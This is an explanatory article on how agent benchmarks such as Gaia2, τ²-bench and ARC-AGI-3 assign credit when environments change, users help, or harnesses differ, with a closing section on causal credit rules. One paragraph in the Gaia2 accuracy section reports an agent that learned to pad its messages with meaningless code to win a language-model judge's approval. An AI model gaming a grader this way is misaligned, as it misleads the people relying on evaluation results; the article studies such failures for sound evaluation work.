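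*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied four checks to 180 passes on Terminal-Bench, which grades command-line tasks by testing the final state. One check looks for copied or made-up answers, and another tests whether the result holds up over five runs. Only 76 of the passes (42.2%) cleared all four checks, with the share ranging from 10.5% (2 of 19) for one model to 57.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Many results were unstable, with 68 of the 180 passes changing score band when the agent repeated the task. Failing a check doesn't prove that the agent didn't do the work, so 42.2% is better read as the share of passes that a cautious reader could rely on than as a corrected score.

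Graders also sometimes reject valid solutions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found eight OSWorld solutions that reached the goal by a valid route that the state checks didn't recognise. The audit used Codex and Claude as judges, and without the screenshots, 12 of Codex's verdicts and 13 of Claude's changed. The paper recommends that benchmarks release the actions, observations, screenshots and state changes along with the scores. Comparing an agent with one that does nothing needs only a list of the tasks the agent passed and the grader's verdict on an empty run of each.

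## What if the environment changes on its own?

The closed-environment argument fails if clerks, friends or timers can change things too. Let $s_T^{0}$ be the final state if the agent does nothing and everything else takes its course. The agent's write actions are a but-for cause of a pass only if

$$F(s_T^{0}) = 0.$$

In a closed environment, $s_T^{0} = s_0$, so a designer can check this by grading the initial state. In an open one, the goal may be false at the start and become true through an outside event (a change the agent did not make).

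*STT-Arena* (2026) calls closed environments static. In its own dynamic environment, time, location or both can trigger a change at any step and force the agent to replan. Real phones and offices are dynamic in this sense too. For example, a friend may cancel dinner while the agent is still booking the table.

### How Gaia2 simulates a changing world

In *GAIA2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) at Meta test agents on a simulated phone with 101 tools and 12 apps, such as email, calendar and cabs. People wrote 800 of the 1,120 scenarios. The other 320 adapt existing scenarios by adding noise or replacing the apps with helper agents.

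The phone runs on Agents Research Environments, a platform that Meta describes in *ARE* (2025). The platform logs everything that happens as a timestamped event. Agent events come from the agent's tool calls, user events from the user, and environment events from the simulation itself. A designer can schedule an event for a fixed time, such as a friend's message one minute after the start, or for a set time after another event. A dependency graph links the events, and each event can happen only after all the events it depends on. Some events also require a condition. For example, a driver can cancel a ride only if one exists.

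In one scenario, a user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother. The agent messages her and reports back. The user then asks the agent to pass the password on to their father as soon as it arrives. While the agent is looking for a reply in the chat app, the mother's reply arrives by email. The agent has to notice the email, send the password to the father and tell the user.

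The simulated clock runs while the model generates its next action. If that takes 40 seconds, 40 seconds pass on the phone, and other events may occur. The clock stops between turns, when the agent has reported to the user and no new message has arrived. An agent with nothing to do can call a tool that skips ahead to the next event, so a scenario lasting hours can run in minutes.

Froger and colleagues measured the effect of generation time by freezing the clock while the model generated text. On the scenarios that test timing, GPT-5 at its high setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. These models are from 2025, and faster ones may lose less. But the comparison shows that a model can choose the right action and still fail because it took too long.

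Given the same starting state and random seed, the environment behaves the same way each time. A designer could therefore run the schedule once with no agent and grade the result. This gives $F(s_T^{0})$ and extends the no-action baseline to a changing environment.

Some outside events are meant to result from the agent's actions, such as a friend's reply to its email, but the simulation only scripts this link. When the harness has the reference actions, it starts the next turn only if the agent passed the last one. It doesn't have them for the test set, so it starts the next turn whenever the agent messages the user. A friend could then reply to an email the agent never sent, although the agent would still fail the scenario for not sending it.

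### The verifier, step by step

Gaia2's grader, the ARE Verifier, compares the agent's write actions with a reference, which is the smallest set of write actions that solves the task. Human annotators write the reference together with the scenario. The verifier ignores read actions, so an agent can search the phone as much as it likes. Messages to the user count as write actions. At the end of each turn, the verifier works as follows:

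1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. If the counts differ from the reference, the agent fails.
2. It sorts the reference actions so that each one comes after the actions it depends on.
3. For each reference action, it looks for an agent action that used the same tool and that it has not already matched to another reference action.
4. It compares the arguments. Some, such as the ID of the email that the agent is answering, must be identical. For others, such as the text of a message, a language model judges whether the two versions are equivalent.
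5. It checks that the agent had already carried out every action on which this one depends.
6. If the reference specifies a delay, it checks the timing. The agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.
7. The agent passes the turn if every reference action has a match, and passes the scenario if it passes every turn.

More compactly, let $O$ be the reference actions and $W$ the agent's write actions. A pass requires a pairing $m$ that uses every action in $O$ and $W$ exactly once, with equivalent arguments in each pair. If action $o$ depends on action $p$, the times must satisfy

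$$t(m(p)) < t(m(o)),$$

and if the reference sets a delay of $\Delta$ seconds between them,

$$\Delta - 5 \;\le\; t(m(o)) - t(m(p)) \;\le\; \Delta + 25.$$

Froger and colleagues use "causality" to mean that the agent did dependent actions in the right order, for example asking the mother for the password before forwarding it to the father. The name can mislead, because this check does not test whether the agent caused the final state. Evidence that it did comes from the verifier, which takes its list of write actions only from the agent.

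### How accurate is it?

Froger and colleagues ran agents with various models on Gaia2 and had people label 450 of the runs as successes or failures. They then compared these labels with the verdicts of the verifier and of a simpler grader, which gives a language model all the agent's actions and the criteria in one prompt. Both the verifier and the simpler grader used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

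| Grader | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Agreement is the share of runs on which the grader's verdict matched the human label. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that were labelled successes, and recall is the share of labelled successes that the grader passed. These figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs were successes, so the language model alone must have wrongly passed about 100 runs, and the ARE Verifier only one or two. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, the verifier's precision was 0.98 and its recall was 0.89.

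The labels recorded the verdict the verifier was expected to give. If an agent solved a task by a route missing from the reference, a labeller following the verifier's rules would presumably have marked the run as a failure. The recall of 0.95 therefore shows that the verifier applies its rules well, but not how many good solutions the rules exclude. To measure that, people who had not seen the reference would have to judge whether each run did what the user asked.

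An agent can also manipulate the language model inside the verifier. An agent trained with an early version of the verifier learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which the language model accepted although it contained no meaningful information. Adding a check on message style fixed this.

### Credit for outside events, and for repairs

Suppose the mother emails the password to the father herself. A final-state check on the father's inbox would then pass an agent that did nothing. The ARE Verifier would fail that agent because it neither forwarded the password nor reported to the user. An agent that does nothing should score zero on all of Gaia2, because every turn has to end with a message to the user, so every reference contains at least one write action.

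The verifier checks the agent's write actions and doesn't inspect the final state. If the agent adds a dinner to the calendar and a friend then deletes it, the agent can still pass because it made the correct write. This is fair to the agent, but the score then measures only whether the agent acted correctly, so a user can't learn from it whether the dinner is still in the calendar.

Matching writes also catches damage that the agent later repairs. Suppose the agent adds a meeting to the calendar with the wrong address, deletes it and adds it again correctly. The final calendar is the same as if the agent had made no mistake. But the agent has used the "add" tool twice and the "delete" tool once, while the reference uses "add" once, so the agent fails at the first step of the check. In their conference talk, Froger and colleagues call this "destroy and repair" behaviour and cite it as one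 reason checking the end state is insufficient.

In a changing environment, an error may have consequences before the agent corrects it. A guest may see the wrong address and set off, or a cab may already be on its way there. In a static test nobody can act on the mistake, so a corrected calendar is as good as one that was right from the start. But the verifier also fails the agent for a harmless error, even if the agent corrects it within a second and nobody sees it.

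### When the reference is wrong

The verifier assumes that no other write actions would do equally well. If the reference uses the Chats app and the agent sends the same text through the Messages app, the agent fails. An agent that sends one email to two people instead of two separate emails would presumably also fail, because the counts differ.

Gaia2's annotators try to prevent this by writing each task so that only one set of write actions solves it. The instructions therefore have to be unusually explicit. For example, a user has to say "after exactly 3 minutes" or tell the agent to report back before waiting for a friend's reply. This makes grading more reliable, but it gives the agent less practice with the vague requests people usually make.

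*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) instead changes the environment just before selected tasks without telling the agent, which can discover the change only by using its tools. The grader compares the agent's results with the requirements for that version of the environment and accepts any equivalent valid outcome, so an agent can still pass by an unforeseen route.

A harder problem arises when an outside event has already met the goal. Suppose the mother sends her email with the password to both the user and the father. A sensible agent sees the father's address on it and tells the user that the father already has the password. Whether this agent passes depends on the reference, which requires only the report if the annotator took the father's copy into account, but also requires forwarding the password if the annotator overlooked it. The table shows how four agents would do if the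 final-state test checks only whether the password is in the father's inbox.

| What the agent does | Final-state check | Reference: forward and report | Reference: report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees that the father has the password and says so | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Forwards the password anyway and reports | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Does nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Sends the password to a stranger, then to the father, and reports | Pass | Fail | Fail |

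Write matching correctly rejects the last two agents under either reference. But with the wrong reference, it fails the agent that understood the situation and passes the one that sent a needless email. The father would have had the password without that email, so a match shows only that the agent performed the action, not that the result depended on it. *LAMB* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, classes an action as redundant if it repeats an effect already in place, yet a reference that doesn't account for the father's copy requires such an action.

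The problem is worse when the right action depends on how quickly the agent works. Suppose the mother sends the father the password herself, two minutes after she emails the user. A fast agent is right to forward the password before then, but a slow agent has nothing left to do, so no single reference suits both. Because ARE lets designers write their own verification code, they could use the log to check whether the father already had the password when the agent acted, and choose the reference accordingly.

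In Froger and colleagues' examples, outside events change what the agent should do, as when a friend moves a viewing to another time, but they don't complete the agent's task. The problem may therefore be rare in Gaia2. It would matter more in a test of office work, where colleagues often finish each other's tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when to stop, for example when a tool that the task requires is broken and has no substitute. In that case the agent should stop because the goal can't be reached, whereas in the password example someone has already reached it.

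### How much does a changing environment lower scores?

The simplest test is to run the same tasks on the live web and on saved copies of it. Zhu and colleagues did this with UniACE, their common harness, on two benchmarks of research tasks. They made the copies by downloading each benchmark's reference sources and checking the content by hand.

| Tasks | Model | Live web | Saved copies |
|---|---|---|---|
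| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

Every score was higher on the saved copies than on the live web, where some reference pages had gone, some sites blocked automated visitors, and some search results were mostly adverts. But part of the difference must come from the saved copies, because they contain the right sources in a cleaner form and leave the agent less to search through. The authors therefore warn against reading the gaps in scores as the causal effect of a changing web.

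In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran each of 519 tasks twice on seven self-hosted websites, once on the normal site and once with a single obstacle added. The instruction and the success criterion stayed the same. Some obstacles were in place before the run, such as a phishing email in the inbox. Others appeared during it, such as a server error or a button that did not respond to a click. Each obstacle had to be one that an agent could detect and work around. The grader compared the site's stored data before and after the run, and the agent passed only if it had made every required change and left protected data alone.

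The obstacles lowered the pass rates of six browser agents by 22.9 percentage points on average. For people who attempted 140 of the tasks, the pass rate fell by 10.0 points the first time and 5.7 when they repeated the same task. The pass rate of Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest agent, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%, and it failed 41.7% of the tasks it had passed on the normal site. These figures imply that about 30% of all tasks went from pass to fail and about 2.5% from fail to pass. Since an obstacle should rarely help, the 2.5% is a rough estimate of how much the results vary by chance, and it is much smaller than the 30%.

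In 75% of their failures, the six agents declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Many of these failures came from one group of obstacles, in which the site returned a false success message without changing the stored data. The agents failed 70% of the 504 runs with these obstacles. In such runs, the final state is better evidence than the attempted actions, because a grader that matched only actions could pass an agent that clicked the right button even though the site saved nothing.

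Enough random noise has a similar effect on Gaia2. Froger and colleagues varied the rate of tool errors and irrelevant events on a subset of 160 scenarios. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% with no noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest.

In these experiments, the right answer usually stays the same and only becomes harder to reach, but in *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) the answer changes. Agents plan trips and meetings in simulated versions of six cities, where traffic, weather and opening hours follow a fixed schedule that the agent can't influence. For example, an agent might choose a restaurant for a group dinner, and then that restaurant becomes unavailable while another extends its hours. The clock moves only when the agent acts, so *LiveGeo* doesn't penalise slow models as Gaia2 does.

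Nine models each ran three times on 149 tasks, in a fixed city and in a changing one. Average success fell from 19.1% in the fixed city to 5.7% when only events relevant to the task occurred, and to 4.0% when unrelated events occurred as well. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model in the changing city, fell from 26.2% to 14.1% and 13.4% in the same two conditions. Some of the drop may come from the grading, because the criteria for changing cities can also cover whether the agent rechecked its decision.

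For three of the models, Zhou and colleagues added a condition in which they told the agent about every relevant event. Average success was 21.9% in the fixed city, 16.3% when the city changed and the agent was told, and 7.2% when it changed and the agent was not told. So about 9 of the 15 points lost came from having to find out what had changed, and the other 6 were lost even when the agent knew. Across all nine models, only about a fifth of the runs that reached a relevant event included a later query about whatever it affected.

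None of these comparisons measures how much undeserved credit a final-state check gives for outside events. That would require an event that helps the agent. A designer could run each task once as normal and once with a scheduled event that completes the work partway through the run, then count how many more runs pass. The designer could then use the logs to tell which extra passes came from agents that noticed the work was done and which came from agents that would have failed without the event.

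## What if a user or another helper does part of the work?

On Gaia2's simulated phone, a friend's email arrives because a designer scheduled it. Customers' actions are harder to plan for because they depend on what the agent tells them, and the agent often needs customers to act. If a customer's phone has no signal because it is in airplane mode, the support agent can't turn the mode off remotely. The customer has to make the change that solves the problem, although the agent may deserve the credit.

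### Two players and one phone

τ²-bench has 114 telecom tasks of this kind. Barres and colleagues call the arrangement dual control. The agent works on the phone company's records with 7 read tools and 6 write tools, and can enable roaming on a line, for example. The simulated user works on a mock phone with 15 tools of each kind, and can switch airplane mode on or off, reseat the SIM card or restart the phone. The two take turns, and in each turn a player either sends a message or calls a tool. Some repairs need both of them. The phone can't use data abroad, for instance, until the agent has enabled roaming on the line.

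The state of this world has two parts, the company's records and the phone:

$$s = (s^{\text{records}}, s^{\text{phone}}).$$

The telecom score depends only on assertions about the final state, such as "the phone has service". The software can also check whether each reference action appears in the trajectory, but the telecom tasks don't use that check for scoring.

In a sample task, a customer has had no service for a few hours. His phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The task's only assertion is that the service status ends as "connected". In the sample run, the agent looks up his account and asks him to check the connection. It then tells him to turn off airplane mode, asks about the SIM card and has him reseat it, after which the signal returns. The agent's only tool call is the account lookup, and the customer performs both write actions, turning off airplane mode and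 reseating the SIM card.

So far, the but-for test has been whether the goal would have held without the agent's write actions. The agent took no write actions in Smith's run, so this test would give it no credit for doing exactly what a good support agent should do. When the user can act, the test has to remove the agent's messages as well. In Smith's case, the test becomes whether Smith would have fixed the phone without guidance.

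### A user who doesn't wait to be asked

Smith might switch off airplane mode before the agent mentions it. If that were the only fault, the phone would reconnect and the agent would pass, even if it had given no help. Because the SIM card is also loose, Smith would have to make both repairs unasked for that to happen. The table shows how the final-state check would score four versions of the run.

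| What happens | Repairs the agent asked for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for both repairs and Smith makes them | 2 | Pass |
| Smith turns off airplane mode unasked, then the agent has him reseat the card | 1 | Pass |
| Smith makes both repairs unasked | 0 | Pass |
| The agent asks for both repairs, and Smith says he has made them but hasn't | 2 | Fail |

Checking for the reference actions wouldn't separate the first three, because all three trajectories contain both repairs. The grader would also have to check the messages to see whether the agent asked for a repair before Smith made it.

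The model that plays the user may well be able to do part of the work. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the user. When they made it the agent instead, with all the tools and no user to guide, it solved about 52% of the telecom tasks. In that test it had the support manual, which the user lacks, but most people can turn off airplane mode without one.

A no-action baseline with an active user would measure the problem directly. The designer pairs the usual simulated user with an agent that sends only a fixed line such as "Please go on", because silence might stall a turn-based conversation. Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three settings, none of which included this baseline. Adding it would have been cheap, since their simulated user cost about $0.06 per task, or less than $7 for all 114. If the user follows its instructions, the baseline's pass rate should be close to zero.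 A pass with a real agent would then be good evidence that the agent's guidance was necessary, even though the user made the repairs.

### Instructions, limited tools and discarded runs

Barres and colleagues try to keep the user dependent on the agent. They instruct the user to call a tool only when the agent has requested it, to ask for one action at a time, and to give out information gradually. The tools return what a person would see on a phone, such as a status bar with no signal. But the rule about waiting for a request is only a prompt instruction, which a language model may not follow. A stricter harness could lock each of the user's write tools until the agent asks for that action.

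Two annotators reviewed each of 200 conversations to see how often the user made errors. They called an error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, and benign if it did not.

| Tasks | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the tools, which leave the user less to invent. (They report no critical errors for telecom in the caption to their counts, but 6% in both the counts and the text.) The samples are small, with three critical errors in telecom and six in retail.

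The labels are also based on whether a user's error prevented the task from being completed, rather than on who deserves credit for completing it. If a user repairs the phone unasked, the error is therefore benign. Because critical errors lead to failures the agent didn't deserve, any undeserved passes must involve benign errors. The counts don't show how many of the five benign errors in telecom helped the agent.

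The banking tasks that *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) later added to the benchmark give the user less room to act alone. The agent has to search about 700 documents to find the bank's rules and some of the tools, including ones that the user can operate. Each task has rules for what the user does at important points. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the user's debit cards, the user reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. Annotators found critical user errors in 4 of 194 runs.

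Shi and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to the missing baseline. They took the documents away from the agents, which could still talk and use their basic tools. The average pass rate fell to about 2%, which is also roughly the share of tasks (two of 97) that test whether an agent avoids making things up when it lacks information. So a user paired with an uninformed agent seems to complete almost none of the real banking work. The telecom user could behave differently, since its tools are available from the start and the repairs are common knowledge.

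Another safeguard is to discard faulty conversations before grading. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that speak to simulated callers on the phone. One language model checks whether the caller kept to its assigned goal, and another checks the caller's speech. If either check fails, the harness runs the conversation again. For four systems, this happened in 12.0% of trials, almost always because the caller's behaviour had drifted. Rerunning these conversations protects the score from some of the caller's mistakes, but it may also favour confusing agents if they tend to make callers drift, because some of their worst work is discarded.

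### Does the user help or hinder on balance?

Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a user. The agent received a ticket describing the problem and what would count as solving it, and it controlled both the phone and the records. The environment was therefore closed again, so the agent must have made every repair itself.

Adding the user lowered the pass rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini, both from 2025. In a third setting, the agent had to guide the user but received the full list of correct actions in advance. Both models did better than in the normal setting, and o4-mini gained more. Guiding a person and working out what to tell them are therefore both large parts of the difficulty. Some of the drop may also come from not having the ticket, because an agent that has to interview a customer doesn't start with a written summary.

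A drop of about 20 points is a net result, like the gap between an agent's score and the no-action baseline. If a user spoiled 25 tasks in a hundred and solved 5 without being asked, the score would also drop by 20 points.

Simulated users seem to be easier to serve than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from the original τ-bench, where customers can only talk. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, 63.6% of these conversations succeeded. When general-purpose models played the customer instead, most gave the agent a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. These models put more details into each message, complained less and were more polite. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

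The extra 14 points can't all come from the simulator's help. The people were paid to play a role, and some of them may have misread their instructions and caused failures. Still, a developer who sees 77.8% should not expect the same result with real customers.

### Seven users for the same agent

The clearest evidence on how much the user matters comes from *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), which varied only the user. It kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the user on 375 tasks from telecom, airline, retail and banking. Each model played the user once per task.

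The agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 with GPT-5.4-mini as the user to 0.796 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. GPT-5.4-mini accounts for about half of this range, since the scores with the other six users were between 0.720 and 0.796. GPT-5.4-mini also broke its instructions most often, which probably hindered the agent and lowered its score.

To measure how well the simulated users followed their instructions, Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 write 2,141 criteria across the tasks, based on what the user in each task had been told. A second model checked the criteria, and Claude then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user. Failing any applicable criterion counted as a breach, and users committed at least one breach in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs.

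The most common kind was telling the agent something before it asked. One user opened a telecom conversation by giving its name and phone number, although the task was meant to test whether the agent would ask for them. Users made this mistake in 480 runs and departed from their goal in 134, for example by giving up early. The effects on the agent's score were very different:

| Kind of breach | Runs | Average change in the agent's pass rate |
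|---|---|---|
| Giving information too early | 480 | −4.3 points |
| Departing from the goal | 134 | −51.5 points |

Each change is the difference between runs with and without the breach for the same user and type of task. Early disclosure produced both gains and losses, and the median change was a gain of 3.3 points.

It makes sense that early disclosure barely changes the score. The agent needs Smith's phone number to find his account, and if he doesn't volunteer it, a good agent asks and he answers. The run can reach the same final state either way, but volunteering the number saves the agent a step. Among successful runs, agents whose users disclosed too much made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average, and all seven users showed the same pattern. The score can't reflect this saved work because it depends on the result.

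A weaker agent might benefit more. GPT-5.5 presumably remembers to ask for a phone number, but an agent that sometimes forgets could pass only because the user supplied it unasked. An experiment with a single agent can't detect this. Jain and Sandhu also didn't assign the breaches at random. Users may disclose more in tasks that give them more to say, and those tasks could differ in difficulty or need a different number of tool calls.

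Most of the runs in which the agent passed but the user breached its own instructions were in telecom, where they made up 39.7% of all runs and about 43% of passes. The agent scored 0.947 in telecom with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user, so its score alone does not show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to its instructions in 47.4% of runs and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the 16% of telecom conversations in which Barres and colleagues found any user error. Part of the difference must come from the users, since Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the user and some of the newer models did much worse. But even GPT-4.1-mini, the closest match, breached its instructions in 26% of runs. Grading against explicit criteria probably catches small slips that a human reader would let pass. The model grader also misses some failures. In 54 telecom runs,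 the user failed to make a change on the phone that the reference solution required, and the grader found no breach in 23 of them. The rates are more useful for comparing users than as exact counts, especially since only one author checked a sample of the criteria and judgements.

### When did the user cause the success?

The 24.4% is not the share of successes that the agent owed to the user, because a breach can be irrelevant to the result or even make the task harder. A breach is irrelevant when, for example, Smith gives a phone number that the agent was about to request. In one run where the breach made the task harder, the user said it was turning off airplane mode but made no tool call, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. The agent passed anyway.

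The user can also be a but-for cause without any breach. For example, the phone would have stayed disconnected if Smith hadn't reseated the card when the agent told him to. This doesn't reduce the agent's credit, because its job was to get the customer to act. Likewise, an agent that relies on a customer's answer can still deserve credit for asking the right question.

Jain and Sandhu don't separately report cases where a user makes a repair unasked, which matter most for credit. Their categories include users who skip a requested action and users who claim an action they never took. The category closest to unrequested help is pre-empting the agent's diagnosis, which they count as a form of early disclosure.

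Whether a breach caused a pass depends on what would have happened without it. A designer can test this by restoring the run to the moment before the breach, replacing the user's message or tool call with one that follows the instructions, and letting the agent continue. The designer has to repeat this several times because the user and the agent are both language models. If the agent passes 19 of 20 continuations, the breach hardly mattered, but if it passes only 2, the pass depended heavily on the user's help. Formulas for dividing credit between the user and the agent would need results from runs like these.

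To reduce the number of reruns, a designer could first label whether the user, the agent or the environment was responsible for each success, then rerun only the doubtful cases. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used a language model to help assign these labels to failures on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. Labeling successes the same way would also show how often the user appears to have done the agent's work.

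### People who step in

Outside simulations, the helper is often the person who assigned the work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, according to its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours.

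This doesn't contradict the announcement, since the definition includes human direction, but it affects what a successful task shows about the agent. A researcher might intervene by approving access to a dataset, or by noticing that the whole experiment rests on a bug and explaining how to fix it. In both cases, the final state is a finished piece of research and the task counts as a success. The figure alone doesn't show how much of the help was of each kind.

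It also can't show how many of these tasks would have failed without the help. People may step in when they see an agent struggling, even if it would have recovered on its own later. So the successes without any intervention, which are fewer than half, are a minimum for what the agents could have done alone. OpenAI could measure the actual share by withholding help from a random selection of tasks and seeing how many still succeed. If that would waste too much research time, it could at least record who started each intervention and what the person supplied. An agent that stops to ask for a missing password is doing something useful, like the support agent who asks Smith to reseat his card.

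eWeek reports a similar difficulty with OpenAI's evidence on productivity. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown substantially, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents.

### One model with two scores

Software can be a helper too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent has to explore each game and infer its rules and goal before it can plan (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 from September 2026.

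According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

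Both of ARC Prize's harnesses are code that connects the model to the game, so each is part of the agent, and the two scores belong to two different agents built around one model. Neither score includes wins that somebody else achieved, because the adapter preserves the model's own work and doesn't play the games. A customer who repairs the phone unasked, by contrast, does part of the agent's task.

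The 37-point difference is a problem only when someone attributes a score to the model alone. One could say that the adapter helps the model by giving it a better memory, or that the Standard harness handicaps it by discarding reasoning it has already done. The right description depends on which setup one considers normal, and the scores don't determine that. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The score with the adapter is more useful to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own software.

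Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so that comparison credits the new model with an improvement that came partly from the adapter. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a large gain over Sol.

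The memory can matter more than how much the model reasons. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect with Sol. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six when its reasoning was retained and long conversations were condensed.

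## How can one success be traced to the agent's actions?

A developer may want to know whether the agent's own actions produced a particular pass. A pass rate can't show this because it averages over many runs. At least three rules can be applied to a single run. They give the same result for the simplest versions of the hotel booking and different results for the rest.

### Three rules and six bookings

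As before, the agent gets credit under the but-for test if the note would have been missing had the agent done nothing and sent no messages.

The last-writer rule needs only the log. It credits the agent if the agent made the last logged change to the booking's special-requests field.

The remaining rule comes from research on actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, not general claims such as "smoking causes cancer." *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies a definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001. The modified definition extends the but-for test by letting us hold some other facts fixed as they actually were when we imagine that the agent had not acted. The agent gets credit if the note would be missing under at least one choice of facts to hold fixed, including the choice to hold none.

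| Case | But-for test | Last-writer rule | Halpern's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent writes the note | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| 2. The note was there from the start | None | None | None |
| 3. A clerk writes it unprompted | None | None | None |
| 4. A clerk writes it because the agent asked | Credit | None | Credit |
| 5. The agent writes it, but a clerk would have done so otherwise | None | Credit | Credit |
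| 6. The agent's faulty call raises an alert, and a clerk adds the note | Credit | None | Credit |

Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under his definition, so the agent gets credit in his column wherever it gets credit in the but-for column. His column also gives the agent credit in case 5.

The last-writer rule fails when the agent's job is to get somebody else to act. A support agent that talks a customer through two phone repairs would get no credit for either, because the customer made both changes. The but-for test wrongly denies the agent credit when a colleague would have done the task anyway. The agent does exactly the same thing in cases 1 and 5, but loses credit in case 5 only because a clerk would have done the task later. Halpern's definition gives the right result in both situations, but like the but-for test it credits the agent for the blunder in case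 6, where the agent caused the note but may not have done so intentionally.

### The clerk who would have done it anyway

Halpern's main example has the same structure as case 5. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits it first and shatters it, but Billy's aim is perfect, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one route to the result cuts off another that would have been enough. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, yet almost everyone would say she broke the bottle.

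To work through the booking, let $A = 1$ if the agent writes the note, $C = 1$ if the clerk writes it on an evening round of the day's bookings, and $N = 1$ if the note is there at the end. Each variable is 0 otherwise. The clerk adds the note only if it is missing, and either person's note is enough, so

$$C = 1 - A, \qquad N = \max(A, C).$$

In the actual run, the agent writes the note ($A = 1$), the clerk finds it and writes nothing ($C = 0$), and the booking ends with a note ($N = 1$).

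To apply the but-for test, we set $A = 0$ and recompute the other variables. The clerk finds an empty field, so $C = 1$ and $N = \max(0, 1) = 1$. The note is still there, so the agent gets no credit.

For Halpern's definition, hold $C$ at 0, because the clerk did not in fact write anything. Then set $A = 0$:

$$N = \max(0, 0) = 0.$$

Without the agent's write, the note would be missing, so the write is an actual cause. The definition also requires that the cause and effect both happened, which they did, and that the cause contain nothing superfluous. The last condition rules out "the agent wrote the note and sent a cheerful greeting", but a single write meets it automatically.

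The clerk gets no credit under this definition. We can add a variable $D$ for whether the clerk makes the round, so that $C = 1$ only if $D = 1$ and $A = 0$. If we set $D = 0$, the agent's note is still in the booking, and holding other facts at their actual values doesn't remove it. The original version of the definition also allowed facts to be changed, so one could suppose that Suzy never threw, and the definition needed an extra condition to stop Billy from getting credit.

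The verdict depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose a developer leaves out $C$ and records only that the clerk was on duty, with $N = \max(A, D)$. Then no fact can be held fixed to separate the agent's write from the clerk's round. Under Halpern's definition, the two together are a cause of the note, and each is only part of that cause. A log meant to support this rule must therefore record what the clerk did or didn't write, as well as who was on duty.

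In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a railway switch, so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. Suppose the model has one variable for "the train went left" and another for "the train went right". If we hold the first at 0 and imagine that the engineer didn't flip the switch, the train never arrives, which makes the flip a cause of the arrival. The equations are the same as in case 5, but crediting the agent with the note seems much more natural than crediting the engineer with the arrival.

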